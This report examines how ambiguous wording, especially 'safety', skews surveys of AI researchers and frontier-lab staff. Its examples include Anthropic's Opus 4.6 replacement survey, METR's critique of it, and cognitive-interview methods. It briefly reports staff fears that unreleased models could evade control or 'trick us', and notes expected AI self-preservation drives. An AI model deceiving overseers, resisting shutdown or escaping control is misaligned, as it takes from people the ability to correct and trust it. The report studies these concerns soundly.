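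AI Impacts, whose 2022 survey asked researchers about the chance of human extinction, repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly 40 percent of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10 percent, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

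Both results can be true, even of the same people. A researcher might think there is a 15 percent chance of extinction and still name fake news as her greatest worry because she already sees it every day. If 100 people answered both questions, 40 of them put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, and three named extinction as their main worry, then at least 37 of the 40 named something else.

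A probability question also asks people to put a number on a danger they might not have thought of. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers also suspect the movement behind some of AI Impacts' funding influenced how it framed the questions. The two surveys also drew on different groups. AI Impacts recruited authors from major conferences and journals, while the UCL team invited researchers with papers on a preprint site, including scientists from other fields who apply AI.

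Open questions have the opposite weakness, because people can leave out a danger they take seriously but rarely think about. The UCL survey also gave respondents a list of possible negative effects of AI and asked them to select any that applied. The use of data without consent was among the three most common choices. When the same researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, only 4.0 percent of answers were about privacy and 1.1 percent about training data. This is partly because people could select several effects but had only one greatest worry. The list may also have reminded them of problems they would not have thought of otherwise.

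When a staff survey item mentions "safety" without defining it, respondents have to decide for themselves which danger it refers to, as they would with an open question, but the analyst has no written answers to sort.

Written answers can be ambiguous too. Karanam notes that many researchers worried about "misuse" but few described a specific case. One wrote that AI is a powerful tool "which can be misused in the wrong hands". The UCL team put this answer under misuse, which they defined as incorrect or inappropriate use. But "the wrong hands" could equally mean criminals, which would put the answer under malicious use. The team put another 1.6 percent of answers in a category called "safety", for people who feared that AI was unsafe but didn't say how. One of them wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Only a follow-up question could have shown what this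 person meant by safety.

### A new definition and a rise in support

Defining "safety" for respondents can make their answers easier to interpret, but changing the definition makes surveys from different years harder to compare. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In it, 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it had at the time, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016.

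Zhang and colleagues warn that different definitions may explain the increase. The 2016 survey defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. In 2019, after consulting researchers in the field, Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend.

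The newer description is probably easier to support, because almost any engineer wants systems to be robust, even one who thinks talk of extinction is absurd. The older definition excluded work whose main purpose was to make systems more capable, which could rule out much work on reliability. The newer description also doesn't obviously cover misuse prevention, since a model that helps its operator plan a cyberattack is doing what its operator intends.

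The researchers' views may also have changed between 2016 and 2019. Everyone in the later survey saw the new description, so the results can't show how much of the 21-point increase came from the wording. A company that redefined "safety" between two annual staff surveys would have the same problem.

The 2019 survey also shows how much the words around "safe" can matter. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was to manage various issues and compared their answers with those of the American public. The researchers gave slightly more importance than the public to making sure that autonomous vehicles are safe, but less to value alignment, defined in the survey as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Researchers can therefore appear more or less concerned about safety than the public, depending on which item an analyst chooses.

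### Specialist terms and plain descriptions

Many AI experts don't know the specialists' terms for safety concepts, so a survey designer can't rely on those terms to avoid the vagueness of "safety". Field surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The alignment problem was better known, but a third of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

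This is partly how any specialist vocabulary works. In the same survey, 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a technical concept from machine learning. People can also agree with a plain description of a danger without knowing the specialist term for it. About half of the experts (51 percent) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence".

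Even a plain phrase like "catastrophic risk" can be ambiguous, and a survey item that used it would not make everyone think of misaligned AI. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. They may have thought that the risks were exaggerated but still serious, or they may have had different catastrophes in mind for each statement. One expert wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people were wrong to assume that catastrophe would come from rogue AI and not from slow harms to society.

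Field suggests that scepticism about catastrophic risk may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, and people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts about AI, chosen at random, and their opinions hardly changed. Some experts may have understood the arguments and rejected them. In staff surveys too, an employee who isn't worried about misalignment may mean something different by "safety" or may simply think the danger is small.

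Opinions also differed by occupation. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while respondents from industry rated it 3.57. The size of the gap is uncertain because safety researchers were only 9 percent of the sample and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

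### Surveys of AI workers

Surveys of AI workers sample people closer to the employees this report is about, but their wording can make the answers hard to interpret. The Movchan Agency's survey combined safety, capability and accuracy concerns in one question, so anywhere from none to all of the 82 percent who kept quiet about a concern could have kept quiet about safety. Mousicos also reports that nearly a quarter of the workers thought their company overstated what its AI could do, and keeping quiet about that would count as silence about a capability concern.

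The reasons people gave for their silence have the same problem, because they cover all three kinds of concern. In the survey, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. These results can't show how often staff at frontier labs keep quiet about any particular danger.

The AIWI survey is open only to frontier lab staff, so it has a better chance of reaching the right people. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The main part takes about five minutes and an optional extension about ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer.

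The survey's central word is "concern", not "safety". AIWI's public description doesn't define "concern", though the questionnaire may. If it doesn't, one employee could answer about a bug that exposes customers' data, another about a model that hides its reasoning, and a third about how a manager treats his team.

The barriers to speaking up probably depend on the concern. Reporting a bug is part of an engineer's normal work, while arguing that the company should cancel its most important launch means challenging its executives. An average across both cases could make speaking up look moderately difficult, when reporting the bug is easy and opposing the launch is nearly impossible. There is still a good reason to keep "safety" broad, because AIWI wants to understand how companies handle concerns in general, and a narrow definition might exclude problems that nobody outside the labs has heard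 of. Examples of what respondents had in mind would make its planned report much more informative.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* avoided some of this ambiguity by using 50 statements about concrete things that AGI labs should do. The survey went to 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Their answers are easier to interpret than a general rating of "safety", but they show what respondents want from labs, not what a particular lab's staff think of their employer.

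### What some lab staff say in public

In July 2026, some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", for tools to slow AI development if needed. The letter initially had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter's purpose as giving "safety and security measures" time to catch up.

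A signature, like a ticked box in a survey, doesn't show a person's reasons. Two people may sign because they want the same slowdown, one worried about cyberattacks and the other about systems that escape human control.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The meaning of "safely" is fairly clear from context, because the sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully". This is close to the catastrophic misalignment reading, and it shows that at least some people at frontier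 labs use "safety" in this sense.

But the article can't show how common that reading is. Its sources chose to talk to a reporter about unreleased models, and a product engineer who thinks of safety as preventing data leaks would have had little reason to do so. Some sources also came from outside the two companies. Gao and colleagues steered their interviews away from superintelligence, while Mills was reporting on fears about control, so it is not surprising that the two sets of interviews give such different impressions of what "safety" means to people who work with AI.

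Some sources thought researchers could find a way to control the models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. In reply, the companies pointed to OpenAI's new safety requirements, which could slow its releases, and to a delay Anthropic had accepted in training a recent model to allow for more security. Two employees could agree that "safety" means keeping control of such models and still disagree about whether measures like these are enough. Their survey answers would then differ because they have different opinions of the company, and a safety culture survey is supposed to measure those opinions.

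## An Anthropic staff survey in which follow-up changed the answers

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five gave answers suggesting that it could. When the company followed up with those five, it found that at least one had answered a different question from the one the company meant to ask. The survey covered model capabilities rather than safety culture, but it shows that staff at a frontier lab can interpret a survey question differently from the colleagues who wrote it.

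Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". If a model reached it, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached it. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that its decision about the threshold rested "primarily on an internal survey". The company concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short, but considered the margin so unclear that it decided to publish a report on the misalignment risks anyway.

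### Five answers that changed

Anthropic asked respondents whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level (L4) researcher at the company within three months. It told them to assume better tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. Eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, so this time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

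Several of the five who said "likely" or "already" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or estimating that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

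An employee who imagined an easier threshold misunderstood the item, while one who became more pessimistic may have understood it but answered too quickly. Anthropic didn't say how many of the five fell into each group, but it told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that one of them "was clearly answering something different". At least one of the five therefore misread the item.

Respondents could read the survey's wording in different ways. A "drop-in replacement" could be a model that writes the code an entry-level researcher would write, or one that also works out which task matters most and whom to ask about it. Staff answered for their own domains, and an infrastructure engineer may picture a different entry-level colleague than a researcher would. Each respondent also had to decide what counted as "modest" improvements in scaffolding.

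Anthropic's summaries left out most of this. The system card explains the five answers in its detailed account of the survey, but its overview says only that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into such a replacement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and its summary of the survey does not mention that five had first answered differently.

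### METR's objections

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR raised several objections to the survey and rated how serious each was.

METR rated the answer options a significant issue. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 45 percent and at 0.1 percent would have ticked the same box. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage. Based on its own experiments with software developers, it also doubted that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

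METR considered the survey's framing and small sample minor issues. The title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and the first sentence described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate, but thought the wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

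METR also gave the follow-up a minor rating. Anthropic had contacted only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, though it had seen only summaries of what they said.

More seriously, METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The employee who "was clearly answering something different" never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. According to METR, an accurate summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer the question. METR removed this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

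METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

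### Checking only one side

METR was concerned about the follow-up putting pressure on employees. Checking only one side's answers would also distort the result, even if every conversation were neutral.

Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model could replace an entry-level researcher and the other 12 think it could not. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, so 1 of the 4 says no and 3 of the 12 say yes. Six people then appear to think a model could replace the researcher. The table shows what happens if the company asks some or all of them what they meant, assuming each conversation reveals the person's true view.

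| | Believers counted as yes | Sceptics counted as yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After rechecking the 6 who said yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After rechecking all 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Rechecking only the six who said yes corrects the answers of the three sceptics among them but misses the believer who said no, so it can lower the count but never raise it. Rechecking only the ten who said no would raise the count to seven.

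In this example, three is still closer to the true number than six, so a one-sided check is better than none. Whether it helps depends on how common the view is. If 8 of the 16 truly believed in replacement and a quarter of each side misread the item, the errors would cancel out and the first count would be correct. Rechecking only the yes answers would then reduce it from eight to six.

Misreadings in Anthropic's survey may not have been equally common among yes and no answers. People who imagined an easier threshold would mostly have said yes by mistake, but others could have imagined a harder one, such as a model whose work never needs reviewing, and said no by mistake. A fair check would also have covered the eleven who said "unlikely", for instance by looking for any who reported enormous productivity gains from using the model. Staff estimated their own gains at 30 to 700 percent. The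 simplest safeguard is to decide whom to follow up with, and what to ask, before seeing any answers.

### Later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but wrote, "We suspect those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model. The earlier drop is weak evidence for this, because that follow-up included only people who had said "likely" or "already", so the numbers couldn't have gone up.

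The difference in follow-up also makes the two surveys hard to compare. The first answers were almost the same, at 5 of 16 and 5 of 18, although "likely" and "a 50 percent chance" don't mean quite the same thing. But someone who saw only the headline results, 0 of 16 and then 5 of 18, might conclude that many more staff now thought a model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic relied less on this survey than on the previous one. It said the main reason for its decision was that staff had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing their colleagues. It described the survey results as "consistent with" this view. Mowshowitz objected that the results needed to rule out the model being such a replacement, and he thought they did not.

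The system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, included an extended staff survey about Mythos Preview, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The survey asked separately about well-defined week-long tasks, ambiguous week-long tasks, and full replacement of an entry-level employee. Staff thought the model would probably manage the well-defined tasks, were almost evenly divided on the ambiguous ones, and mostly didn't expect full replacement. Splitting the question probably reduces misreadings, because someone impressed by the model's work on well-defined tasks can say so without also predicting that it will replace a colleague.

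When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it based its conclusion on daily use, benchmark trends and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, including estimates of productivity. It did not report a replacement survey. The company publishes only some of the internal measures, for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore have less to examine than they did with Opus 4.6, when METR could find faults in the survey because it had seen the questions.

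### Faster work or more valuable work

Anthropic's staff surveys contain another ambiguous word, "productivity". Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant by this. On one straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would gain as much from the model as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Anthropic warned that gains on individual tasks don't translate directly into faster research, and estimated that the speed of overall progress had less than doubled.

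METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to separate two meanings of productivity, speed and value. It measured speed by asking workers how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value by asking how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

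The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the other nine-tenths, the week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. By that measure the employee is almost four times as fast, even if the website had little value.

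METR believes that people often think of speed when surveys are meant to measure value. It guesses that Anthropic's staff do this too, comparing how long their current tasks take with how long the same tasks would take without AI, which would inflate their estimates. METR didn't interview them about this, however. It also designed two of its own value questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but despite careful wording the answers differed noticeably, and respondents disagreed about which version was most intuitive.

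METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about an earlier METR study in which developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. As with "safety", what people learn at work may affect their answers. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

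### What applies to safety items

Anthropic's replacement item was much more specific than a typical safety culture item. It included a job level, a time limit and a probability, and the respondents worked with the model themselves. An item about "safety" that doesn't define the word can be read in more ways, so respondents probably misunderstand it at least as often. But Anthropic's survey can't show how often that happens or which meanings of "safety" staff have in mind, because it was about a model's capabilities and covered only technical staff.

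Anthropic had a written threshold, so it could reasonably tell an employee that he had been thinking of a different threshold. But an employee who takes "safety" to mean protecting teenagers hasn't made a mistake unless the safety culture item defines the word. A follow-up question can reveal what she meant, but the company shouldn't use it to persuade her to change her answer.

Pressure is likely to be a bigger problem too. Saying that a model could replace an entry-level researcher doesn't criticise anyone, but an employee who says that launches compromise safety is criticising managers. If she gets a personal message about that answer, she learns that the company knows she gave it. An anonymous survey protects her, but it prevents the company from going back to particular respondents as Anthropic did. METR's advice to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff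 makes sense for estimating the value of AI, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a safety culture survey, since managers may be the people staff are worried about.

One-sided follow-up could make a safety score especially misleading. Suppose a company wants to know about catastrophic misalignment and contacts only the staff who disagreed with "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here". Some turn out to have been thinking of software bugs, so the company removes their answers and its score improves. But employees who agreed because they were thinking of content filters still count in the company's favour.

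## Cognitive interviews with lab staff

Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers suggested that a model could replace a researcher. In a cognitive interview study, researchers interview people regardless of their answers, usually before the survey goes out. No frontier lab has published such a study, so a company would have to borrow methods from schools, hospitals and general survey research.

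### Writing down the intended reading

An interviewer can't tell whether an employee has misread an item unless somebody has first written down what it was supposed to mean. In *Instruments for school self-evaluation* (2017), Faddar, Vanhoof and De Maeyer tested a survey in which school staff describe how their school works. Before the interviews, they had the survey's developers fill in a form for every item, stating how respondents should interpret it, what they should think about and how they should use the answer options.

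For "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here", a company's form might look like this:

- Interpretation: "Safety" means preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The company compromises it by skipping or shortening a check it had planned.
- What to think about: launches by the whole company in the past 12 months, including launches for internal use only.
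- Answer options: the five options express how far the statement is true of those launches. Staff who know nothing about any of them should leave the item blank.

Filling in the form may reveal that the people behind the survey disagree about what "safety" means. A board member may want to know about catastrophic misalignment, while the executive who pays for the survey means content filters. A company may also choose a broad meaning that covers all four readings, in which case an employee who thinks only of filters has part of the intended meaning. The Antwerp researchers had a middle category for such cases, where a respondent said at least one thing that matched the developers' intention.

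### The interview

Researchers choose a varied set of people for cognitive interviews. At an AI company, that means including content policy specialists, product engineers, misuse investigators and alignment researchers, as well as people in sales, law and finance, who will receive the same survey. Each group should include both recent hires and managers.

In guidelines from the University of Michigan, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend interviews of about an hour, in at least two rounds so that researchers can test their revisions. An interviewer who asks about each item in detail can cover only a few in an hour.

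There are two main ways to find out what a respondent is thinking. In thinking aloud, respondents say whatever goes through their minds as they answer. Most people need practice at this, so the Antwerp researchers asked participants to walk through their homes in imagination, counting the windows and describing what they saw. The other way is to ask follow-up questions, called probes. An interviewer could use both for the launch-date item:

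1. "Please answer this as you would in the real survey, and say aloud whatever you are thinking."
2. "How did you arrive at your answer?"
3. "What events came to mind?"
4. "What did you take safety to mean here?"
5. "What would count as compromising it?"
6. "Whom were you thinking of when you read the word 'here'?"
7. "How did you choose between the answer options?"

The probe about events comes before the one about meaning because people asked for a definition may give an official one instead of the one that guided their answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call the official definition the person's manifest concept.

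These probes are neutral because the employee has to supply the content. A leading probe to avoid is "Were you thinking about the risk of losing control of a model?" An engineer who had been thinking about an outage might say yes to be polite or because it sounds like the answer a serious person would give. The probe would also keep that risk in his mind for every later item. It helps to tell employees at the start that "nothing in particular" is a good answer to any probe.

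### Whom the item is about

The Antwerp study suggests that the probe about "here" is worth the time. Faddar and colleagues interviewed 20 teachers, middle managers and principals at four primary schools. Some items began with "I", while others began with "In this school" and were about the staff as a whole.

Respondents often answered items of the second kind about people other than those the item meant. One item stated that everyone in the school had a critical attitude towards their own actions. One teacher answered about how self-critical they were. Another wondered whether the item meant the management or the team, assumed it meant the principal, and disagreed with the statement. Some principals and middle managers rated only the staff they managed, not themselves. At a school with two campuses, a middle manager who worked at both answered for both, while teachers answered for their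 own campus.

The survey had already gone through expert review and a pilot test, and neither had removed these problems. The study can't show how common they are, because the researchers wanted to identify kinds of problems rather than count them. But an AI company has similar divisions. If executives and staff each take "here" to mean the other group, they will be rating different people.

Principals struggled with terms such as "administrative activities" just as teachers did, although the researchers thought principals might be more familiar with the vocabulary of school management. A company therefore shouldn't assume that senior staff who helped write its safety policy will understand a safety item as intended.

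### Sorting what people say

After the interviews, coders read the transcripts and assign each respondent's explanation to a category. A scheme for the word "safety" could have seven categories. The remarks in the table are invented.

| Code | What the employee had in mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Keeping disallowed material out of outputs | "The week we spent on the self-harm filter." |
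| Product reliability | A product that works as it should | "That outage in March." |
| Misuse prevention | Stopping people from doing serious harm with a model | "Whether someone could write malware with it." |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Preventing large-scale harm from systems with unintended goals | "Whether it would behave the same once it could resist being shut down." |
| Mixed | Two or more of these | "Mostly filters, but also hackers." |
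| Other | A different meaning, such as injuries at work | "People driving home after two nights without sleep." |
| No specific meaning | A general impression | "I just think we're a careful company." |

For a mixed reading, the coder should also note which kinds of safety the employee mentioned and which one decided the answer. For example, if an employee thought of both filters and hackers but chose "Disagree Slightly" because of the hackers, the company learns something about misuse prevention but very little about content moderation.

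"No specific meaning" counts as a finding, because someone who answers from a general impression of the company might give it the same mark whichever kind of safety the item named. If many staff do this, the item measures the company's reputation among its employees, and defining "safety" more clearly may not change their answers much.

Coders should record the senses of "compromised" and "here" separately, since an employee can understand one word as intended and misread another. The Antwerp team judged every answer in three stages: how the respondent interpreted the item, what they thought about and how they used the answer options. With 20 people and 20 items, that made 1,200 judgements, and in 360 of them the respondent's thinking matched the survey developers' intention only partly or not at all.

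### How many people to interview

Suppose that a share p of the staff have a particular reading, and researchers interview n of them at random. Each interview misses the reading with probability 1 − p, so the chance of hearing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one in ten employees understands "safety" in a particular way, ten interviews give a 65 percent chance of hearing that interpretation at least once, and 22 interviews give a 90 percent chance.

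This assumes that every interview brings out the interviewee's reading. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, add a term d for the chance that researchers notice a problem when it occurs, which changes the formula to 1 − (1 − dp)^n. If interviewers bring out only six in ten of these readings, 22 interviews give a 74 percent chance of detection instead of 90, and reaching 90 percent takes 38 interviews. For a rarer problem, affecting one respondent in twenty, Blair and Conrad calculate that a 95 percent chance of detection takes 58 interviews if interviewers never miss it and 148 if they notice it only 40 percent of the time.

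They also tested how many problems small samples miss. They took 60 questions from established surveys, deliberately damaged the wording of each one, and had ten interviewers who didn't know about the flaws conduct 90 interviews. Coders found 210 different problems across the 90 interviews. The researchers then drew many random samples of various sizes from them. On average, samples of five interviews revealed 47 of the 210 problems, samples of ten about a third, and samples of 20 half. It took 50 interviews to find 80 percent.

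Small samples were better at finding the problems that experts considered most damaging, but they missed some of these too. Even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of these problems had less than a 50% chance of being found.

These results may exaggerate how many interviews an ordinary survey needs. The questions were unusually bad on purpose, and most of the interviewers had little experience with the method. Some of the 210 problems may also have been false alarms, which accumulate with more interviews as real problems do. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that five or ten interviews can show an item is free of problems. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round, and prefer a few careful interviews to many superficial ones. Careful interviewing raises d, so a company can partly make up for a small sample with better interviews.

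The formula applies to each team separately. Spreading 22 interviews over four teams gives each team five or six, so a reading that one in ten members of a team share has a 41 to 47 percent chance of coming up in that team's interviews. Raising that chance to 90 percent in each team would take 22 interviews per team, or 88 in total. A sample of any size that includes no alignment researchers will miss a reading that only they have.

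The odds of finding a particular reading are somewhat better in small teams, because each interview that doesn't find it noticeably raises the chance that the next one will. If three people in a team of 30 have a reading, ten interviews have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them. In a team of five, researchers can interview everyone.

The formula gives the chance that a reading of "safety" will come up in the interviews, not how common that reading is among staff. If one of ten randomly chosen employees mentions misuse, the share of all staff with that reading could plausibly be anything from under 1 percent to about 44 percent. If none of the ten mentions it, a quarter of the staff could still have that reading. The real uncertainty is greater, because cognitive interviewers pick people for variety rather than at random. Interviews can show that a reading exists and what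 leads people to it, but measuring how many people share it takes a larger survey.

### Revising the item and testing it again

After the first round, researchers rewrite the items that caused trouble and try them on new people, because someone who has already spent an hour discussing the word "safety" can no longer give the new wording a fair test.

In *The Response-Process-Evaluation Method* (2025), Wolf, Ihm and colleagues argue that existing methods lack clear rules for this stage. Under their method, members of the group that will take the survey answer written questions about each item. Researchers revise the items and test the new versions, then publish a validation report for each item. The report gives the intended interpretation, the population that took part, the percentage who understood the item as intended, and examples of common misreadings.

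*The Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences (INOE)* (Taves, Ihm and colleagues, 2023) used the method on a survey about unusual experiences, such as hearing voices or sensing an invisible presence, in the United States and India. The words "religious" and "spiritual" pose much the same problem as "safety". About 40 percent of Americans report a religious or spiritual experience that changed their lives, but this figure doesn't show what they mean by those words. One person may mean hearing the voice of God, and another the birth of a child.

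Taves and colleagues tested items on batches of about five people and revised them until 20 people had evaluated the final wording. They asked respondents, for instance, to put an item in their own words or describe an experience that fitted it. About half of the questions worked as intended in both countries, according to UC Santa Barbara. The researchers could not validate some items taken from existing surveys, and concluded that those items cover a wider range of experiences than researchers intend.

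A company using this method would need a pass mark. *Making sense of the extraordinary*, a later study that used the method, provisionally accepted an item when coders judged that at least 80 percent of respondents had understood it or probably had. With 20 respondents, that means 16, so a safety item could pass even if all four alignment researchers in the group read it differently from everyone else, which is the problem the company is looking for. Taves and colleagues tested their items separately in each country, and a company could do the same with its teams.

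An item can also pass by luck when so few people are interviewed. If only 65 percent of staff understood an item as intended, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that 16 or more of 20 interviewees did. A company that tried four such wordings in turn would have about a 40 percent chance of approving one of them. Testing the final wording on new respondents would catch many of these lucky passes.

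Interviews also can't replace a trial of the whole survey. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) learned this when it revised its widely used hospital survey on patient safety culture. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* describes how researchers first tested draft items in cognitive interviews with hospital staff to check that they were easy to understand and relevant to patient safety. But in a 2017 pilot, the new version, which had fewer negatively worded items than the old one, produced much more positive scores. This raised concerns about acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

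AHRQ brought back negatively worded items and some items from the old survey, edited others, and ran more cognitive interviews. In 2019 it piloted the revised survey in 25 hospitals, randomly assigning staff to the old or new version. The revision took 56 cognitive interviews in all, and the pilot had about 4,400 respondents. The interviews helped make the items clear, but only comparing many people's scores could show that clear items were producing flattering answers.

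### Can people report what they were thinking?

The most basic objection to cognitive interviews is that people have limited access to their own thinking. Blair and Conrad accept that some mental processes leave little to report. A person who formed an opinion long ago may recall it without reasoning and can only say "I just know that". An employee who decided last year that her company is reckless may answer the launch-date item this way. Blair and Conrad also point out that a person who doesn't understand a question gets stuck, which an interviewer can notice. Someone who misunderstands it answers without hesitation. Different readings of "safety" are nearly always of the second kind.

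However, researchers don't need a complete account of an employee's thinking to find out whether she had filters or malware in mind. People can probably report the subject of a thought more reliably than the process that led to it. Some further evidence for the method comes from at least three studies, cited by Blair and Conrad, in which problems found in small sets of cognitive interviews recurred in later survey interviews when nobody had corrected them.

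Blair and Conrad suggest that thinking aloud may be better at revealing difficulties with memory, while specific probes may more easily reveal words that people misunderstand. The Antwerp researchers got little usable material from thinking aloud, even after the training exercises, and recommend systematic probes for finding problems in surveys like theirs. Lab staff may give more useful verbal reports than average, since more educated respondents did in one study that Blair and Conrad cite.

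The interviewer could also check an employee's explanation by asking her, after the probes, to rate the company on each of the four kinds of safety. If she says she was thinking of misuse, her original answer should usually be closest to her rating for misuse. One mismatch means little, but frequent mismatches would suggest that employees' explanations don't describe what produced their answers.

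A second objection is that probes create the meanings they are supposed to uncover. An employee who ticked "Agree Slightly" without much thought may feel obliged to produce a definition when an interviewer asks for one. This is a serious problem for a word as familiar as "safety", because almost everyone at an AI company could improvise a definition. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that interview participants are likely to think harder about questions than ordinary respondents do, so interviews may miss the hasty readings of employees rushing through a forty-item survey.

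Thinking aloud helps guard against interviewer bias, even if it produces little material. *The devil is in the detail*, a guide to cognitive interviewing in global health, lists a lower risk of this bias among the advantages of thinking aloud. The Antwerp researchers had every participant start this way so that probes wouldn't distort their spontaneous thoughts. If an employee mentions a delayed filter before the interviewer has asked anything, the interviewer can't have suggested it. Coders should mark whether each reading came up spontaneously or only after a probe, and treat the prompted readings with more caution.

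Another safeguard is to let people finish the survey before the interview, so that probes can't influence their answers. Westat's *Draft HSOPS 2.0 Cognitive Interview Guide* (2015), written for the hospital survey, opens by thanking participants for completing the survey. But by the time of the interview, people may have forgotten what they were thinking, or may reconstruct it from the box they ticked. A company could use both approaches with different employees and see whether the same interpretations appear.

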